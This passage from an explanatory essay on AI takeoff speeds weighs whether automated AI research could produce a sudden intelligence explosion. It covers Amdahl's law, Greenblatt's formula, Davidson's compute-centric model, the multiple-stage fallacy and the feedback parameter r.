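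Amdahl's law with a fixed share of one fifth limits the speedup from extra labour to fivefold. Greenblatt's formula has no such limit, and a millionfold increase in labour would bring almost 2,000 times the progress. The two give fairly similar results for small increases in labour but very different results for large increases, which nobody has observed.

A clever AI might get around the shortage of chips by learning more from small experiments. If tests at one-hundredth of full size were reliable, the same chips could run a hundred times as many. But small tests can give misleading results. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tried it only at the small size might reject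 it.

Improvements also come from work where one new idea would have limited effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better methods made training 3.7 times more efficient over those years, and better data made it 12 times more efficient. Much of the work on data is collecting, extracting and filtering text. The experiment used very small training runs and covered only the first stage of training, so the balance may differ in the largest models.

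Adoption is the last bottleneck, because hospitals, factories and governments take time to change how they work, however capable AI is. Slow adoption limits the effects of a jump more than the jump itself, because an AI company can use a new system in its own research without waiting for anyone's approval.

### Multiplying the five steps

The five-step argument holds only if every step is true. If each step has a 70% chance of being true, the whole argument has a chance of 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. At 90% each, the chance is about 59%.

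The calculation is valid only if each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps hold. Suppose step 4 has a 50% chance. Step 5 has a 90% chance if step 4 holds and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is 70%. The chance that both steps hold is 50% × 90%, or 45%. Multiplying their overall chances would give 50% × 70%, or 35%, which is too low. The steps could easily be connected like this. For example, a machine that suddenly found a way to train AI with a hundredth of the computation would also have removed much of the bottleneck in step 5.

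Yudkowsky warns that people often use this kind of multiplication to make a claim look less likely than it is, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination, but Trump won it. Passing the early stages was evidence that Silver had misjudged Trump's appeal, so the chances at the later stages should have been much higher than 50%.

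People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so a sceptic can lower the overall probability just by splitting the argument into more steps. Ten steps at 90% each have a joint probability of only 35%. The calculation also leaves out other routes to a sudden jump, such as spare hardware.

For it to be more likely than not that all five steps hold, they need to average about 87% each. In the weak form of the argument, which requires only resource limits, the first two steps are close to certain, so the other three need to average about 79%. That is hard to justify, because step 3 has no track record, Christiano's argument counts against step 4, and the bottlenecks count against step 5 in most fields. A lower figure still leaves a chance of a sudden jump that deserves attention.

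### Rapid gains from ordinary ideas

A machine that thought just as people do could still transform research if it thought faster. Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as human ones, doing a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. They would probably need less, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that at such speeds other inputs would limit progress.

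Copying has a similar effect. If a company with 1,000 researchers could run 100,000 copies of an AI system as good as its typical researcher, and each copy worked 24 hours a day instead of eight, its research labour would rise about 300-fold. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 23 times as fast, even without more chips. This example does not require any ideas that people could not have, though the formula may not hold for such a large increase.

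In 2023 Davidson built a detailed model of this process for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by economic value, to being able to automate all of it. The answer depends on effective compute, which combines three things:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

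Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though anything from ten to 100 million times seemed plausible. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and crossing the gap would take about eight years. If AI also sped up the research, the best guess is about five years. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and a tenth of the runs took less than ten months.

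Davidson expects the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year, mainly because AI researchers would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold. In Davidson's model, AI improves continuously with research effort, so even the fastest runs need no sudden insight. Some of the model's numbers are out of date. It has algorithmic efficiency doubling each year, and at that rate algorithmic progress alone would take 13 years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would take about five.

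The model also leaves out delays in training and deploying systems, which would slow the transition, and most kinds of sudden breakthrough, which would speed it up. Davidson used his judgment to adjust for these, keeping a median of three years but giving a 3% chance that the transition would take less than about five weeks. He therefore treated a sudden jump as possible but not the main scenario. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* contrasts his gradual picture with one in which a single key insight takes AI from pattern matching to true intelligence.

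### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Automated AI research leads to an explosion only if AI becomes better at research faster than the research becomes harder. Suppose AI systems do all the research and take 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software, which also doubles the amount of research labour they can do. The next doubling would take them nine months if it needs 1.5 times as much work, but 18 months if it needs three times as much.

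| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 times | 18 months | 113 years |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses this with an equation from the economics of growth. A is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, and δ is a constant:

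rate of improvement in A = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>

The number λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With computing power fixed, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Davidson uses a single number, r, which equals λ/β in this model. Progress explodes if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. The table assumes λ is 1.

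Ideas become harder to find in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears, because ideas can get harder to find without getting harder quickly enough to prevent one. There were about 21 doublings in that time, so each needed only about 15% more researchers than the last, far less than the 100% at which the feedback would stop speeding up. If doubling the number of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated. Chip research also needed new factories and a great deal of money, which clever researchers alone could not supply.

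Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI software. Davidson suggests dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. He warns that this can overestimate r, because companies have been using more computing power each year and some methods work better in larger training runs. During a software explosion, computing power would stay about the same.

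In Davidson's made-up example, new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when a company compares them at the new, larger size, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the old size. If research inputs tripled over the same year, using the old-size figure would lower r from about 1.1 to about 0.83, and the forecast would change from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, but even a small correction could change the forecast if r is close to 1.

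Each round of a feedback loop takes time, even when the loop is strong. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early model in which AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, then in one year because the AI researchers run twice as fast, then in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which the model predicts infinite speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can happen only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero, which it argues is very unlikely. If no round could take less than a month, growth would settle at one doubling a month, which is still more than 4,000-fold a year, until some other limit slowed it.

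An explosion of this kind, like a cascade of concepts, could be extremely fast without a sudden jump. Automated research could also be dangerous without causing an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Someone can therefore worry about very rapid change without believing that AI could have ideas beyond human reach.

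### What evidence would strengthen the argument?

The best evidence for step 3 would be a practical success that depended on an idea people could not learn. For example, an AI system might keep designing much better batteries using a concept that chemists could not learn to apply.

For step 4, one sign would be a single model that broke sharply from a smooth trend of improvement, such as the trend in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), after OpenAI had published its own. Both companies' losses have fallen over time. If a model's loss were far below its company's earlier curve despite a similar amount of computing power, that would suggest a major new idea. However, pretraining loss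 doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, so it could miss a jump. Another sign would be competitors with similar resources failing to catch up for a year or more.

For step 5, outsiders would need to know how much of the progress inside AI companies comes from ideas and how much from chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do and how each company divides its computing power. If progress kept speeding up while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, the bottleneck would be weaker than Greenblatt's formula implies. Companies could also report how long each round of improvement takes, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends. If that time fell from months to days, there would be much less reason to expect bottlenecks to absorb a sudden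 gain.
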